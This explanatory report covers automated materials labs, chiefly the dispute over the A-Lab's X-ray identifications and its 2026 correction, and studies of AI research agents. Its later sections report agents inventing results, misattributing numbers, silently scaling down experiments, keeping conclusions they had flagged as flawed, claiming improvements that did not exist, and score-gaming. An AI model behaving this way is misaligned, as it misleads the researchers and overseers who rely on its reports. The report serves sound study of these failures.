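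A laboratory can also estimate how many faults it missed by comparing two checks that work differently. Suppose that in one month the cameras find 20 faults and the controls find 15, with 10 faults on both lists. The controls found half of the faults that the cameras found, so if the two checks are independent, the controls probably found about half of all the faults. Since the controls found 15, there were about 30 in total. The two checks together found 25, so about five went unnoticed.

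This estimate is probably too low, because some faults escape both checks for the same reason. If a supplier puts the wrong powder in a bottle and the laboratory uses it for both the samples and the control, the camera will show the right bottle in the right place and the control will match last week's. To catch the error, someone has to test the powder or make the control with powder from another supplier.

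## Can software tell what was made? The dispute over the A-Lab

In November 2023, the team behind the A-Lab in Berkeley announced that its robots had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. The lab used software to identify what each powder contained. Within months, other chemists argued that the A-Lab had discovered nothing new and that its software had misidentified most of the powders. In a 2026 correction, the team stood by most of its identifications but said "new" had meant only new to the laboratory's software.

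Both sides were interpreting the same X-ray measurements.

### How X-rays identify a powder

Atoms in a crystal repeat regularly, so they form evenly spaced layers. X-rays reflected from successive layers reinforce each other at certain angles and cancel at the rest. The strongest reflection from a set of layers appears where

2 × spacing × sin θ = wavelength

A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so some always lie at the right angle. The instrument sweeps through the angles and records a row of peaks, which chemists label by 2θ, twice the angle in the equation. The positions of the peaks give the distances between layers. The heights of the peaks depend on which atoms sit where, because atoms with more electrons scatter X-rays more strongly.

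Chemists identify a powder by comparing its peaks with those of known crystals. Mixtures are harder to identify because their ingredients' patterns add together and the peaks overlap. Different crystals can also have nearly identical patterns.

The standard way to compare a pattern with a proposed answer is Rietveld refinement:

1. The chemist proposes one or more crystal structures that may be in the powder.
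2. The software calculates the pattern they would produce.
3. It adjusts the proportions of the ingredients, the dimensions of the crystals, the widths of the peaks and the background until the calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one.
4. The chemist looks at what is left over, such as a measured peak that the model doesn't explain or a predicted peak that isn't there.

A single percentage summarises the misfit:

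misfit = 100 × √(Σ w(measured − calculated)² ÷ Σ w × measured²)

The sums run over all the angles, and w gives more weight to the more precise readings. A low misfit is encouraging, but Wu and Sun (2026) warn in *AutoXRD* that no single number of this kind can establish that a structure is correct. Suppose the detector counts about 100 X-rays at every angle. Random variation is about 10 counts, so even a perfect model has a misfit of about 10%. If the detector counts 10,000 at every angle, a model that is 5% wrong everywhere has a misfit of about 5%. The wrong model has the lower misfit because its data are more precise.

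### What the A-Lab reported

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) chose targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. They picked compounds that were calculated to be stable, or very nearly so, and that were missing from the main database of measured structures. The robots tried 353 recipes. The team originally reported success with 41 of 58 targets, or 71%, and its chemists later made two more by hand.

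Two programs interpreted the X-ray patterns. The first was a neural network, which the team trained separately for each target on simulated patterns of the target and of known materials containing the same elements. A hundred variants of the network voted on what was in the powder. The second then carried out the Rietveld refinement to estimate the proportions. If the target made up less than half of the powder, the laboratory looked for a better recipe.

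The refinement program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering the misfit and a penalty for crashing the software or taking too many steps without improvement. Szymanski and colleagues trained it on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. That seems like very little training for targets containing 33 elements.

### Four kinds of error

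Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the results on social media soon after the paper appeared. He and Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton then re-examined all 43 compounds and published their findings in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the compounds as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. The critics found at least one error in 35 of the 36 full successes.

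| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| A very poor fit, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were in the predicted order | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

The numbers add up to more than 36 because some compounds had several errors. Only CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, had none. But the A-Lab team's list of earlier reports includes a mineral of the same composition, which geologists described in 2023, after the team had submitted its paper.

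Mg₃MnNi₃O₈ is an example of a poor fit. A peak at 18.4° would be 59% as high as the strongest peak if the magnesium and nickel atoms were in the predicted order, and 33% as high in the known disordered form. The A-Lab's model made this peak much too high. It also accounted for almost none of a peak just above 30°, which the critics attribute to a different known oxide in the mixture.

The most common error, reporting a crystal as ordered without evidence, comes partly from how the database works. In many crystals, two metals can occupy the same kind of position, either in a regular pattern (an ordered crystal) or at random (a disordered one). The calculations behind the Materials Project must assign a specific atom to each position, rather than an average such as one-quarter nickel, so the database contains only ordered crystals. A disordered material that chemists have known for decades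 can therefore appear in it as an ordered one that nobody has made.

### One compound worked through

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the crystal structure of table salt. They mix in any proportion to form a solid solution, a single crystal in which the two metals share the same positions at random. The database instead predicted a form of Mg₃NiO₄ in which nickel occupies the corners of each cube of the crystal and magnesium occupies the centres of the faces.

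In that crystal, layers parallel to a cube face alternate between an equal mix of nickel and magnesium atoms and magnesium alone. At one angle, X-rays from the two kinds of layer are exactly out of step and would cancel if the layers were identical. But nickel has 28 electrons and magnesium 12, so the layers scatter differently and some of the signal survives. An ordered crystal should therefore produce a peak at that angle, while a disordered one produces none.

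The spacing between matching layers equals the length of the cube, 4.203 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The usual copper X-ray source has a wavelength of 1.541 Å, so:

sin θ = 1.541 ÷ (2 × 4.203) = 0.183

This gives θ = 10.6°, so the peak should appear at about 21.1° on the 2θ scale. Leeman and colleagues point out that the A-Lab's pattern has no peak there.

The cube's length also gives the composition. It is 4.214 Å in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in pure nickel oxide, and in a solid solution it falls almost in proportion to the nickel:

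share of nickel = (4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26

About a quarter of the powder's metal atoms were nickel, as intended, but the atoms were not in the predicted order. The powder was an ordinary solid solution of magnesium and nickel oxides, and the A-Lab team's own list includes a 1992 study of such mixtures with 6% to 86% nickel.

The team had fitted a disordered structure to this powder. Its method allowed this whenever the predicted structure fitted badly and the chemists suspected disorder. The critics see this as changing the prediction to match the result.

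### Trying known materials first

Leeman and colleagues propose a rule for anyone who claims a new material. Besides showing that the new structure fits the pattern, the chemist must try to fit every known material that could plausibly have formed, including unreacted ingredients, contaminants and simpler compounds of the same elements. If known materials explain the pattern adequately, there is no reason to claim a new one.

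The rule matters because a good fit is evidence for a structure only if the alternatives fit worse. Suppose a chemist thinks beforehand that an ordered compound has a 20% chance of forming and its known disordered version has an 80% chance. If both would produce the same pattern, a perfect fit leaves the chance that the compound is ordered at 20%. Now suppose the ordered compound would show an extra peak 95% of the time, and the disordered one would show a similar peak only 2% of the time. If the peak is missing, the chance that the compound is ordered falls to about 1%.

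Mg₃NiO₄ is close to the second case. Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, a lead compound containing tin and antimony, is an example of the first case. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so they scatter X-rays almost equally, and the ordered and disordered crystals have almost identical patterns. The critics fitted the A-Lab's data well with some tin oxide and the known disordered compound, which belongs to the same family as Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

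The critics' count of 24 compounds without evidence of order therefore includes some where the X-ray data contradict the prediction, which shows that the A-Lab hadn't made something new. For the others, the data can't settle whether the prediction was right, so the A-Lab may have made something new but hadn't shown that it had.

A program can apply the rule, because it too can fit known materials if somebody gives it a suitable list. Duhem's problem remains, since a bad fit may come from an error in the list or the instrument, but the rule would have caught many of the A-Lab's doubtful claims.

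### The correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab with Yan Zeng, defended the results in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) quotes him as having "no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". He said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The formal correction appeared more than two years after the paper, in January 2026, according to Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues made three main changes:

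- They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".
- They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. That left 40 reported successes among 57 targets.
- They re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, upheld 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work.

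The success rate fell from 71% to 63%.

In the re-analysis, the chemists checked whether any known material other than the target could explain the peaks, much as the critics had recommended. They report that in all 36 cases they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But they count a disordered version of the target as the target if it has the same composition and basic structure. By that standard, the solid solution of magnesium and nickel oxides is a success.

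That standard is reasonable for judging whether the laboratory can make a requested powder. It can't show that the laboratory discovered anything, because making the known material counts as a success.

### What the numbers measure

The critics and the team both use the figure 36, but this is a coincidence. The critics' 36 are the full successes, including the two that people finished by hand. The team's 36 include partial successes and leave those two out.

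| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 35 of 36, from the critics | Full successes with at least one of the four errors |
| 36 of 40, from the A-Lab team | Reported successes that people confirmed, whether ordered or disordered |
| 38 of 42, from the team's list of earlier reports | Compounds made or possibly made, by robots or by hand, for which the team found an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition |

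The last row largely settles the question of novelty. Even by the team's own count, only four of the 42 had no earlier report, and the team thinks one of those probably belongs to a known family. Finding the earlier reports required searching the literature rather than running more experiments. Software can do that too, and the A-Lab's software did screen out many known compositions, but it missed others because they weren't in the sources it searched.

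The two sides still seem to disagree about what some of the powders contained. A poor fit doesn't prove that the target was absent, so the critics' 18 poor fits are compatible with the team's later confirmations. But the critics proposed specific alternatives for some powders; for KMn₃O₆, they thought one or more known potassium manganese oxides more likely. Their paper doesn't assess the team's new fits, which came nearly two years later. The critics also had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, without the instrument's settings, and they don't claim that their own fits are definitive.

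Both analyses relied on the same X-ray patterns, so neither was a reference measurement. Measuring which elements are in individual grains of the powder would be a more independent check. Leeman and colleagues note that many chemical societies require composition data for new materials. This check would not settle every case, since ordered and disordered Mg₃NiO₄ contain the same elements in the same proportions.

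The figure of 36 out of 40 also covers only reported successes, so it doesn't measure how often the software missed a target that was present. Such a miss would have made the laboratory search for a better recipe when it already had a good one.

Misidentifying a by-product can also mislead the search. The A-Lab built up a list of 88 reactions between pairs of ingredients and used it to skip recipes whose outcome it could predict, which shrank the search by up to 80%. One entry lists KMn₃O₆ as the product of potassium carbonate and manganese oxide, an identification the critics dispute. If an entry is wrong, the laboratory may skip a recipe that would have worked, and no later experiment will expose the mistake. Szymanski and colleagues expect that incomplete identification would only make the search less efficient. That is plausible for most errors, but they didn't measure the effect.

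### The people made mistakes too

Many readers took the episode as a lesson about software. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that until AI can account for atoms sharing positions, "a knowledgeable human is needed to analyse the data".

But knowledgeable people had been involved from the start. They decided that disordered products would count, and they analysed patterns by hand when the automatic fit was poor. For Mg₃NiO₄, the robots' attempt had officially failed. The software's list of reactions includes magnesium oxide and nickel oxide forming MgNiO₂, a known disordered compound of the same kind. People reground the powder, reheated it and reported a pure sample of the target. The journal's reviewers then accepted the paper, with its claim of 41 novel compounds.

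So human review failed before publication but worked afterwards, when specialists in this kind of chemistry examined every compound. This is a good argument for expert review, but a weaker one for simply having a person check the results.

In their peer-reviewed article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) treat the A-Lab as a warning about oversight. A page later, they praise an autonomous laboratory for confirming "several previously unreported inorganic compounds" with experts checking the results. This appears to be the same study, since their citation gives the same authors and year as the A-Lab paper.

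An earlier robot study also needed a correction because of a misidentified compound. Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow built a robot that mixed chemicals and learned to predict which combinations would react. After trying about a tenth of roughly 1,000 combinations, it could predict the rest with more than 86% accuracy, according to the group's later review, *Robotic Modules for the Programmable Chemputation of Molecules and Materials*. In *Controlling an organic synthesis robot with machine learning*, Granda, Donina and colleagues (2018) reported four new reactions that the search had led to.

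The robot only had to detect that something had reacted. Chemistry World reported at the time that the team isolated and characterised the products by hand. In *Author Correction* (2019), Granda and colleagues revised the text and two figures because of the "misidentification of compound 22". Since people had identified the products, this error can't be blamed on automated analysis. It changed the reported identity of one product and did not affect whether the robot could find reactive mixtures.

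### Software that gives more than one answer

Several of the A-Lab's researchers have since written a program that is better at admitting doubt. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Dara*, describe how it searches systematically through combinations of known materials:

1. It collects the known crystal structures that contain only elements present in the sample, and discards duplicates and very unstable ones.
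2. It quickly scores each structure by how well its peaks match the measured ones, with a penalty for predicted peaks that are missing from the data.
3. It runs a Rietveld refinement on the promising ones.
4. It adds a second material to explain the remaining peaks, then a third, up to five, and stops when another material barely improves the fit.
5. It reports all the combinations that fit about equally well.

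A chemist can add a predicted structure to the list, and the program compares it with the known ones. This roughly implements the critics' rule. For Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak should count against the ordered structure. For the tin and antimony compound, the program should report that the two versions are indistinguishable.

Fei and colleagues tested Dara against Jade, a widely used commercial program. The first test used 20 mixtures of known powders. The second used 20 products of reactions in the A-Lab. Nobody knew for certain what these products contained, so the researchers counted the patterns in which each method explained every peak.

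| Test | Dara | Jade | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known mixtures, 8-minute scans | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | not tested |
| Known mixtures, 2-minute scans | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 | not tested |
| Reaction products, every peak explained | 15 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

These are good results, but a program that fails on one mixture in seven would still get 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. The expert had seen Dara's suggestions, so the comparison between them is not fully independent. An analysis can also explain every peak and still be wrong, as happened with the tin and antimony compound.

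Dara did worse than the expert on only one pattern. It chose the wrong crystal form of yttrium oxide and left a peak near 20° unexplained. The powder's main ingredient also had a small peak there, so the program treated the peak as already explained.

Dara's most useful result may be its analysis of a powder it couldn't fully identify. The sample contained six elements, and Dara found four explanations with misfits between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four included the same two main ingredients but differed in a minor third one, because very different materials could each account for a peak near 36.5°. Software that reported only the explanation with the lowest misfit would have left out the other three. Dara can instead recommend another measurement, such as an analysis of the elements in the sample. A robot could make that measurement, though at present Dara's results mostly go to a chemist.

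Language models could also use some knowledge of chemistry to help choose between explanations. Dara sometimes proposes pure lithium or sodium for powders measured in open air, where either metal would react. A chemist would immediately rule these out, and Fei and colleagues suggest that a language model could too.

Language models still make serious mistakes in this work. Wu and Sun gave ten of them 134 diffraction tasks, including 34 complete analyses of measured data. The average score was 57.8 out of 100, and the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1. In one task, nine of the ten accepted a new fit because its misfit was lower, even though it left a new peak unexplained, which a chemist would normally treat as a reason to reject it. One task doesn't establish an error rate, and newer models may avoid the mistake.

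Simple rules helped considerably. The researchers' software can reject a fit if too large a share of the peaks is unexplained, even when the misfit is low. With a set of checks on whether to accept a result, GPT-5.6 Luna's score on the relevant tasks rose from 72.5 to 90. A final scientific review, which the model carried out itself, raised its score on another set of tasks from 62.7 to 79.8.

All these programs have more trouble with new materials, whose structures aren't in any database. Fei and colleagues found that Dara then tends to return either nothing or a poor fit. For example, it failed to identify a well-studied family of battery materials because its database had no structure for them. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) notes that unexplained peaks may come from a new material or from contamination.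 *XMatcher* (2026), another recent program, keeps an expert in the process because real samples routinely involve impurities, overlapping peaks and imperfect databases. A laboratory that makes known materials can probably leave most identifications to software and send the ambiguous ones for another measurement. A laboratory that hopes to discover materials will need outside checks most often on its best results.

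## Do AI agents draw the right conclusions from results?

Even a correct result won't fix an agent's mistake if the agent misreads it, or understands it but carries on as before. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from computational research, where the experiments are programs and an agent can run hundreds in a week. A large test from November 2026 is closer to laboratory research.

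### Good measurements, poor analysis

In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present Q-DevBench, a set of 37 tasks from condensed-matter physics, which studies solids and liquids. Eighteen tasks involve electrical measurements, 17 involve images of surfaces, and two involve calibration or choosing between physical models. Physicists supplied data from real experiments, and the team turned each data set into a virtual instrument. When an agent sets a voltage or a magnetic field, the software usually returns what the real device measured at that setting, or interpolates between nearby readings.

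One task asks for the temperature at which a thin material becomes superconducting. Near that temperature, the voltage across the material grows as a power of the current:

voltage ∝ currentᵃ

The transition is at the temperature where a = 3. To find it, the agent has to sweep the current at several temperatures and calculate a for each one. The sweeps count as measurement and the rest as analysis. An agent can record accurate curves and still report the wrong temperature because it fitted the wrong part of them.

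Ten agent configurations, each pairing a model with its maker's coding software, tried every task five times, for 1,850 runs. They met 70 to 83% of the measurement criteria, which covered finding the instruments, setting up sweeps, collecting data and making basic plots. They met only 28 to 46% of the analysis criteria, such as choosing the right formula and extracting the right number. Mistakes in quantitative analysis accounted for about 36% of what the answers lacked, and mistakes in operating the instruments for about 1.5%.

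Agents show a similar weakness in computational research. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents questions that published machine-learning papers had already answered, but withheld the methods and answers. Even the best agent scored below 50 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of its claims were right with how many of the known findings it recovered. Most errors came from planning the research and forming conclusions, and fewer came from writing or running the code.

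### Why did clean data help so much?

Cai's team also gave nine of the configurations the original data as files, with no instruments to run. All nine improved. Claude Opus 4.6 met 79% of the analysis criteria, up from 46%, and GPT-5.3-codex met 81%, up from 44%. The agents therefore knew much more physics than their first scores suggested.

This test changed two things at once, so it doesn't identify the cause. It removed the long session of tool calls and error messages, which may have distracted the agents from the physics, and it replaced the data they had collected with a complete, clean set. If the long session was the problem, a laboratory could pass the data to a fresh agent, but that wouldn't help if the first agent had measured too few points or the wrong range. Testing a fresh agent on the first agent's data would distinguish the two explanations. The high measurement scores suggest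 that most of the data were usable, but they don't prove it.

The grading also differed slightly between the two tests. In the full test, one language model reviewed the agent's code and a second used that review when scoring the answer. The clean-data test skipped the code review, which may have affected the scores.

Even with clean data, the best agents missed about a fifth of the analysis criteria. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help in the full test. Two comparisons showed gains of about 0.1 on a four-point scale, which could be due to chance.

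The grader was a language model, so its mistakes affect all these figures. Cai and colleagues had another model rescore 207 of the runs. It gave the same score 79% of the time and was slightly more generous on average. But both graders worked from the same code review, so any mistake in it would have affected both scores, and the team didn't broadly check the scores against human graders. The models tested also predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the percentages are probably out of date. The virtual instruments leave out most drift and hysteresis (a response that depends on what the instrument did before), so even a current agent might do worse on real equipment.

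Scores also depend on the difficulty of the question. The team automatically generated 47 more tasks from published papers, and these were narrower than the original tasks. The average score on them was 3.07 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.88 on the original tasks. A laboratory that asks its agent one well-defined question every night may see far fewer errors than in the main results.

### Can agents update their beliefs?

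Updating a belief is partly arithmetic, which recent models can do. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models in invented worlds where a protein belongs to one of eight classes and six experiments help identify its class. The models received the starting probability of each class and exact rules for how likely each result was. The researchers compared the models' answers with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

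When the models had to answer immediately, the probability they gave the true class was, by the end, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner's. Some of the same models also support reasoning before they answer. When they could do so, they came close to the correct probabilities, and one matched the ideal reasoner throughout.

A harder version needed a simulation to work out the probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but could not run code, so it invented the output of one. Once it had a Python tool, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the ideal.

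These tests told the models which hypotheses to consider and how reliable each experiment was. In a laboratory, an agent has to come up with the hypotheses, estimate each experiment's reliability, and notice when a result bears on its beliefs.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this in more than 25,000 runs across eight kinds of task. In one, agents added reagents to a simulated solution to identify the metals in it. In another, they operated a real atomic force microscope, which maps a surface with a tiny probe. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models tested, then labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief in a sample of the agents' written reasoning.

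| What the written reasoning showed | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one conclusion | 7% |

The labels agreed well with those of human experts on 25 runs. The 26% is a share of all runs, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it doesn't mean that agents ignored three refutations out of four. An agent may also use a result without writing that it did. And ignoring some evidence isn't always harmful. Agents did it most often in routine procedures (82% of runs), including some where the best of them scored close to the maximum.

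It mattered more when agents had to work out something hidden, such as the structure of a molecule. On those tasks, they ignored evidence in 60% of runs, and even the best configuration scored below 60% on the hardest versions. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all old by late 2026. These results, and those from the agents that did equally well on shuffled results, show that an agent can run experiments without learning much from them, but not how common this still is.

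### When the evidence contradicts a familiar idea

To test directly whether an agent revises its beliefs, researchers can give it evidence against something it has good reason to expect. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) does this with simulated worlds whose physical laws differ slightly from the real ones. For example, gravity weakens with distance raised to the power 2.3 instead of 2. The agent sees a table of measurements with neutral labels and has to find the law.

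The agent recovered the altered gravity law in four out of five runs. In one of them, it rejected Newton's exponent because the orbit slowly rotated, which Newton's law doesn't predict for a single orbiting body. So an agent can reject a famous law when the data clearly conflict with it.

By contrast, only one run in five recovered the true drag law, in which force grew with speed to the power 1.6. In another run, the agent's own analysis supported a power of about 1.54, but the agent chose the textbook power of 1 because it was simpler. This wrong law still passed the prediction test, which had an error limit of 10%. Its errors were about 2% on the rest of the same motion and 8% on a new one.

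That weakens the argument that later experiments expose earlier mistakes. They can expose a false law only where it and the true one predict noticeably different results, and an agent satisfied with its law has little reason to look for such cases. However, the study is small and unfinished. Chauhan had graded 22 of 60 planned runs, and only two of those used unaltered laws, so the results don't establish that familiarity caused the errors.

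*Position* (Eulig, 2026) describes an agent that drew both a right and a wrong conclusion in a single run, while trying to use the timing of detector signals to tell particles apart. It rejected a false belief that the researcher had planted, because the data contradicted it. It then chose its own measure and defended it with three claims that its own tables contradicted. Of 15 agents tested without a known answer to aim for, four defended a measure with physics that didn't fit their data. Agents may give up a belief they were given more easily than an explanation they have just produced, although one run can't establish that.

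Better record-keeping may help. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that makes an agent state how probable each hypothesis is and link every change to specific evidence. An agent that only planned its work went from hypotheses to tests to evidence without ever stating a belief and revising it. With the protocol, the hypotheses the agent accepted had started with about the same probabilities as the ones it rejected, so its first guesses hadn't determined the outcome. The protocol can't guarantee that the agent interprets the evidence correctly, but a reviewer can see which result changed a probability and check that result first.

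### Giving up too soon

An agent can also take a result too seriously. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its language model and extra money for computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

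The agents did the engineering without help, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent, looking for a way to detect when new data no longer resemble a model's training data, tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a fundamentally different approach. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion the reviewer called "a huge leap".

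Kirgis's agents should have run better tests before giving up on an idea, because a negative result from a weak test is poor evidence against it, just as a missing signal means less when the spectrometer may be broken. The models in the invented protein worlds could weigh a result correctly when told how reliable the experiment was, but Kirgis's agents had to judge reliability themselves.

AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded to fundamental objections much as they did to minor ones, by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The AI reviewers never had a good paper to judge, so their rejections don't show that they could recognise one.

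On smaller matters, the agents did correct themselves. One ran a comparison that overturned its paper's main claim, and accepted the result. The other found a statistical error behind a surprising reversal. Neither exaggerated its results to improve its paper. After the researchers told the lead agents to double-check, they also caught five results that their helper agents had invented or misreported.

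The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written both. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they had to present even a null result as a finding. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses when it repeated one project with different software. It did find a realistic data set, though, while the first agent had mostly worked without one.

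### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) covers far more projects in less depth. Eight agents each attempted 100 tasks based on published research in seven sciences. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical flaw in its own work and still reported the same conclusion. In 77.5%, it drew a conclusion that its method didn't support.

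One agent compared a simple way of forecasting a building's heating and cooling load with a neural network. The agent began its summary by reporting that the simple method had 22.4% less error. But the neural network had learned so little that it did little better than predicting the average every time. In its own review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it didn't retrain the network or change the summary.

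The 82.5% figure is somewhat uncertain because an AI judge assigned the labels. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, but the researchers have less confidence in this group of failures than in the others. The study has no human comparison, and scientists also publish conclusions that their own limitations sections undermine.

If the figure is even roughly right, much of this problem can be fixed automatically. The agent has already written down what is wrong, so software could block the report until the agent repairs the experiment or withdraws the claim. This check can't catch an explanation that the agent never considered.

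The agent also should not decide for itself whether it has made progress. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a preliminary pilot in which an agent tried to improve a product step by step while simulated users, out of its reach, measured the effect. The agent reported an improvement in all 54 rounds, but the measurement showed none in 56% of them.

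A second AI system that read the whole product, the latest changes and its own earlier verdicts did little better, and 44% of the changes it accepted had made things worse. It made no false approvals on another task, where reading the product was enough to tell whether it met the goal. So a measurement can correct an agent when careful reading can't, provided the measurement decides which changes are kept.

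### Invented results

Some agents report results they never obtained. Fei, Liu and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-max. All eight systems were about equally likely to draw conclusions that the evidence didn't support. Better models may therefore largely stop inventing results but still overinterpret real data.

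Many numbers that AI agents appear to invent are real results that they mislabel. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 open problems. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers as honest accounts of the work. The researchers checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files, but came from a different run, measure or experiment than the paper claimed.

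The misplaced numbers are hard to catch, because a program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87 to 95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also checks whether the surrounding text describes the right source. It approved 85 numbers, and people could trace 78 of them. But those 85 were only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and most of the others were fine, so somebody still has to check the ones it didn't approve. The 21 out of 135 is also uncertain, because a different AI judge, given 30 of the papers, passed twice as many of them as the first judge had.

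Agents also misreport what they did. *Beyond Execution* (2026) examined 30 attempts by agents to reproduce published computational experiments. In six of them, the agent reduced the scale of the experiment, for example by training a model for less time, and did not mention this in its report. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science. It also found fabricated results and identified experimental rigour as the agents' main weakness.

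### How far does this apply to laboratories?

Inventing a result should be harder in a well-run laboratory. The instrument can write each reading, with the sample's identity and the time, to a record that the agent can't edit. Software can then copy the numbers from that record into the report. This would also prevent most misplaced numbers and reveal any missing replicates. It wouldn't help with invented explanations, because the record doesn't contain explanations.

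AI agents probably misinterpret laboratory results at least as often as computational ones. Rerunning a program with the same settings usually gives the same output, but repeating a chemical reaction may not, so an agent can more easily explain away an unwelcome laboratory result. Laboratory experiments also cost more, which makes an agent more likely to run a small, weak test and less likely to repeat it. The failure study excluded purely wet-lab papers, so it can't show how large these effects are.

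The task matters as much as the setting. When the goal is to find the best recipe, a statistical optimiser can update on the results, so the agent's interpretation of each one matters less. The computational studies are more relevant when the agent has to explain why a recipe works. GPT-5 gave such an explanation for spermidine in the protein study, but testing it required a direct comparison that nobody had yet run.

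## Can an agent raise its score without improving the experiment?

An agent can interpret every result correctly, report it honestly and still make no progress, because a score can rise for reasons unrelated to the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, *AI Finds A Way*, 2026). Metric gaming means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure.

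People decide which detector readings count towards an agent's score, and the agent can improve those while the rest of the experiment gets worse. This is possible even if physical results are "hard to hack", as Cubuk of Periodic Labs argues, because physics determines only what the detector reads.

Suppose a laser is meant to form four equally bright spots, and the score measures only how evenly the light is divided among them. One setting puts 80% of the light into the spots, in shares of 23%, 20%, 19% and 18%. Another puts 10% into each spot and scatters the other 60% elsewhere. Even with accurate readings, the second setting gets the better score, although it puts only half as much light into the spots.

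Replicates don't help here, because the four dim spots would score well every time. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, since a simple optimiser would arrive at the same setting.

### Circuits and compounds that fooled their tests

Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a 2002 attempt to build a circuit that oscillates 25,000 times a second without capacitors, which normally set the timing. Software connected ten transistors in different ways, scored each physical circuit, and bred new designs from the best ones.

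The score was the strength of the output plus a term for how steady its frequency was and how close it was to the target. Layzell counted strength even when the output was only noise, because a random circuit almost never oscillates and the search needed somewhere to start.

Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits, when checked with an oscilloscope, produced only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. They had become radio receivers, with metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial and the transistors amplifying signals from nearby computers. These circuits scored well because the radio signals were steady enough over each measurement, which lasted two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles at the target frequency.

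The experimenters had anticipated a similar problem and gave no credit for frequencies of 60 hertz or less, so that hum from the British mains, at 50 hertz, wouldn't count as an oscillation. The rule didn't exclude signals from the computers. The oscilloscope wasn't always a neutral check either, because some circuits in earlier experiments included it in their electrical path and stopped working when somebody unplugged it.

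Drug discovery has a similar problem. Laboratories test large collections of compounds for any that act on a particular protein, often by measuring a change in light. *Target Engagement Assays in Early Drug Discovery* lists several causes of false hits. Background fluorescence can distort the reading, and compounds that clump together can scatter light or make the protein clump too. Other compounds act on the detector. According to *Aggregating Behavior of Phenolic Compounds*, resveratrol, a substance in red wine, blocks the firefly enzyme that produces the light in some tests. If chemists take dimmer light as a sign that a compound has switched off a gene, resveratrol will look like a success.

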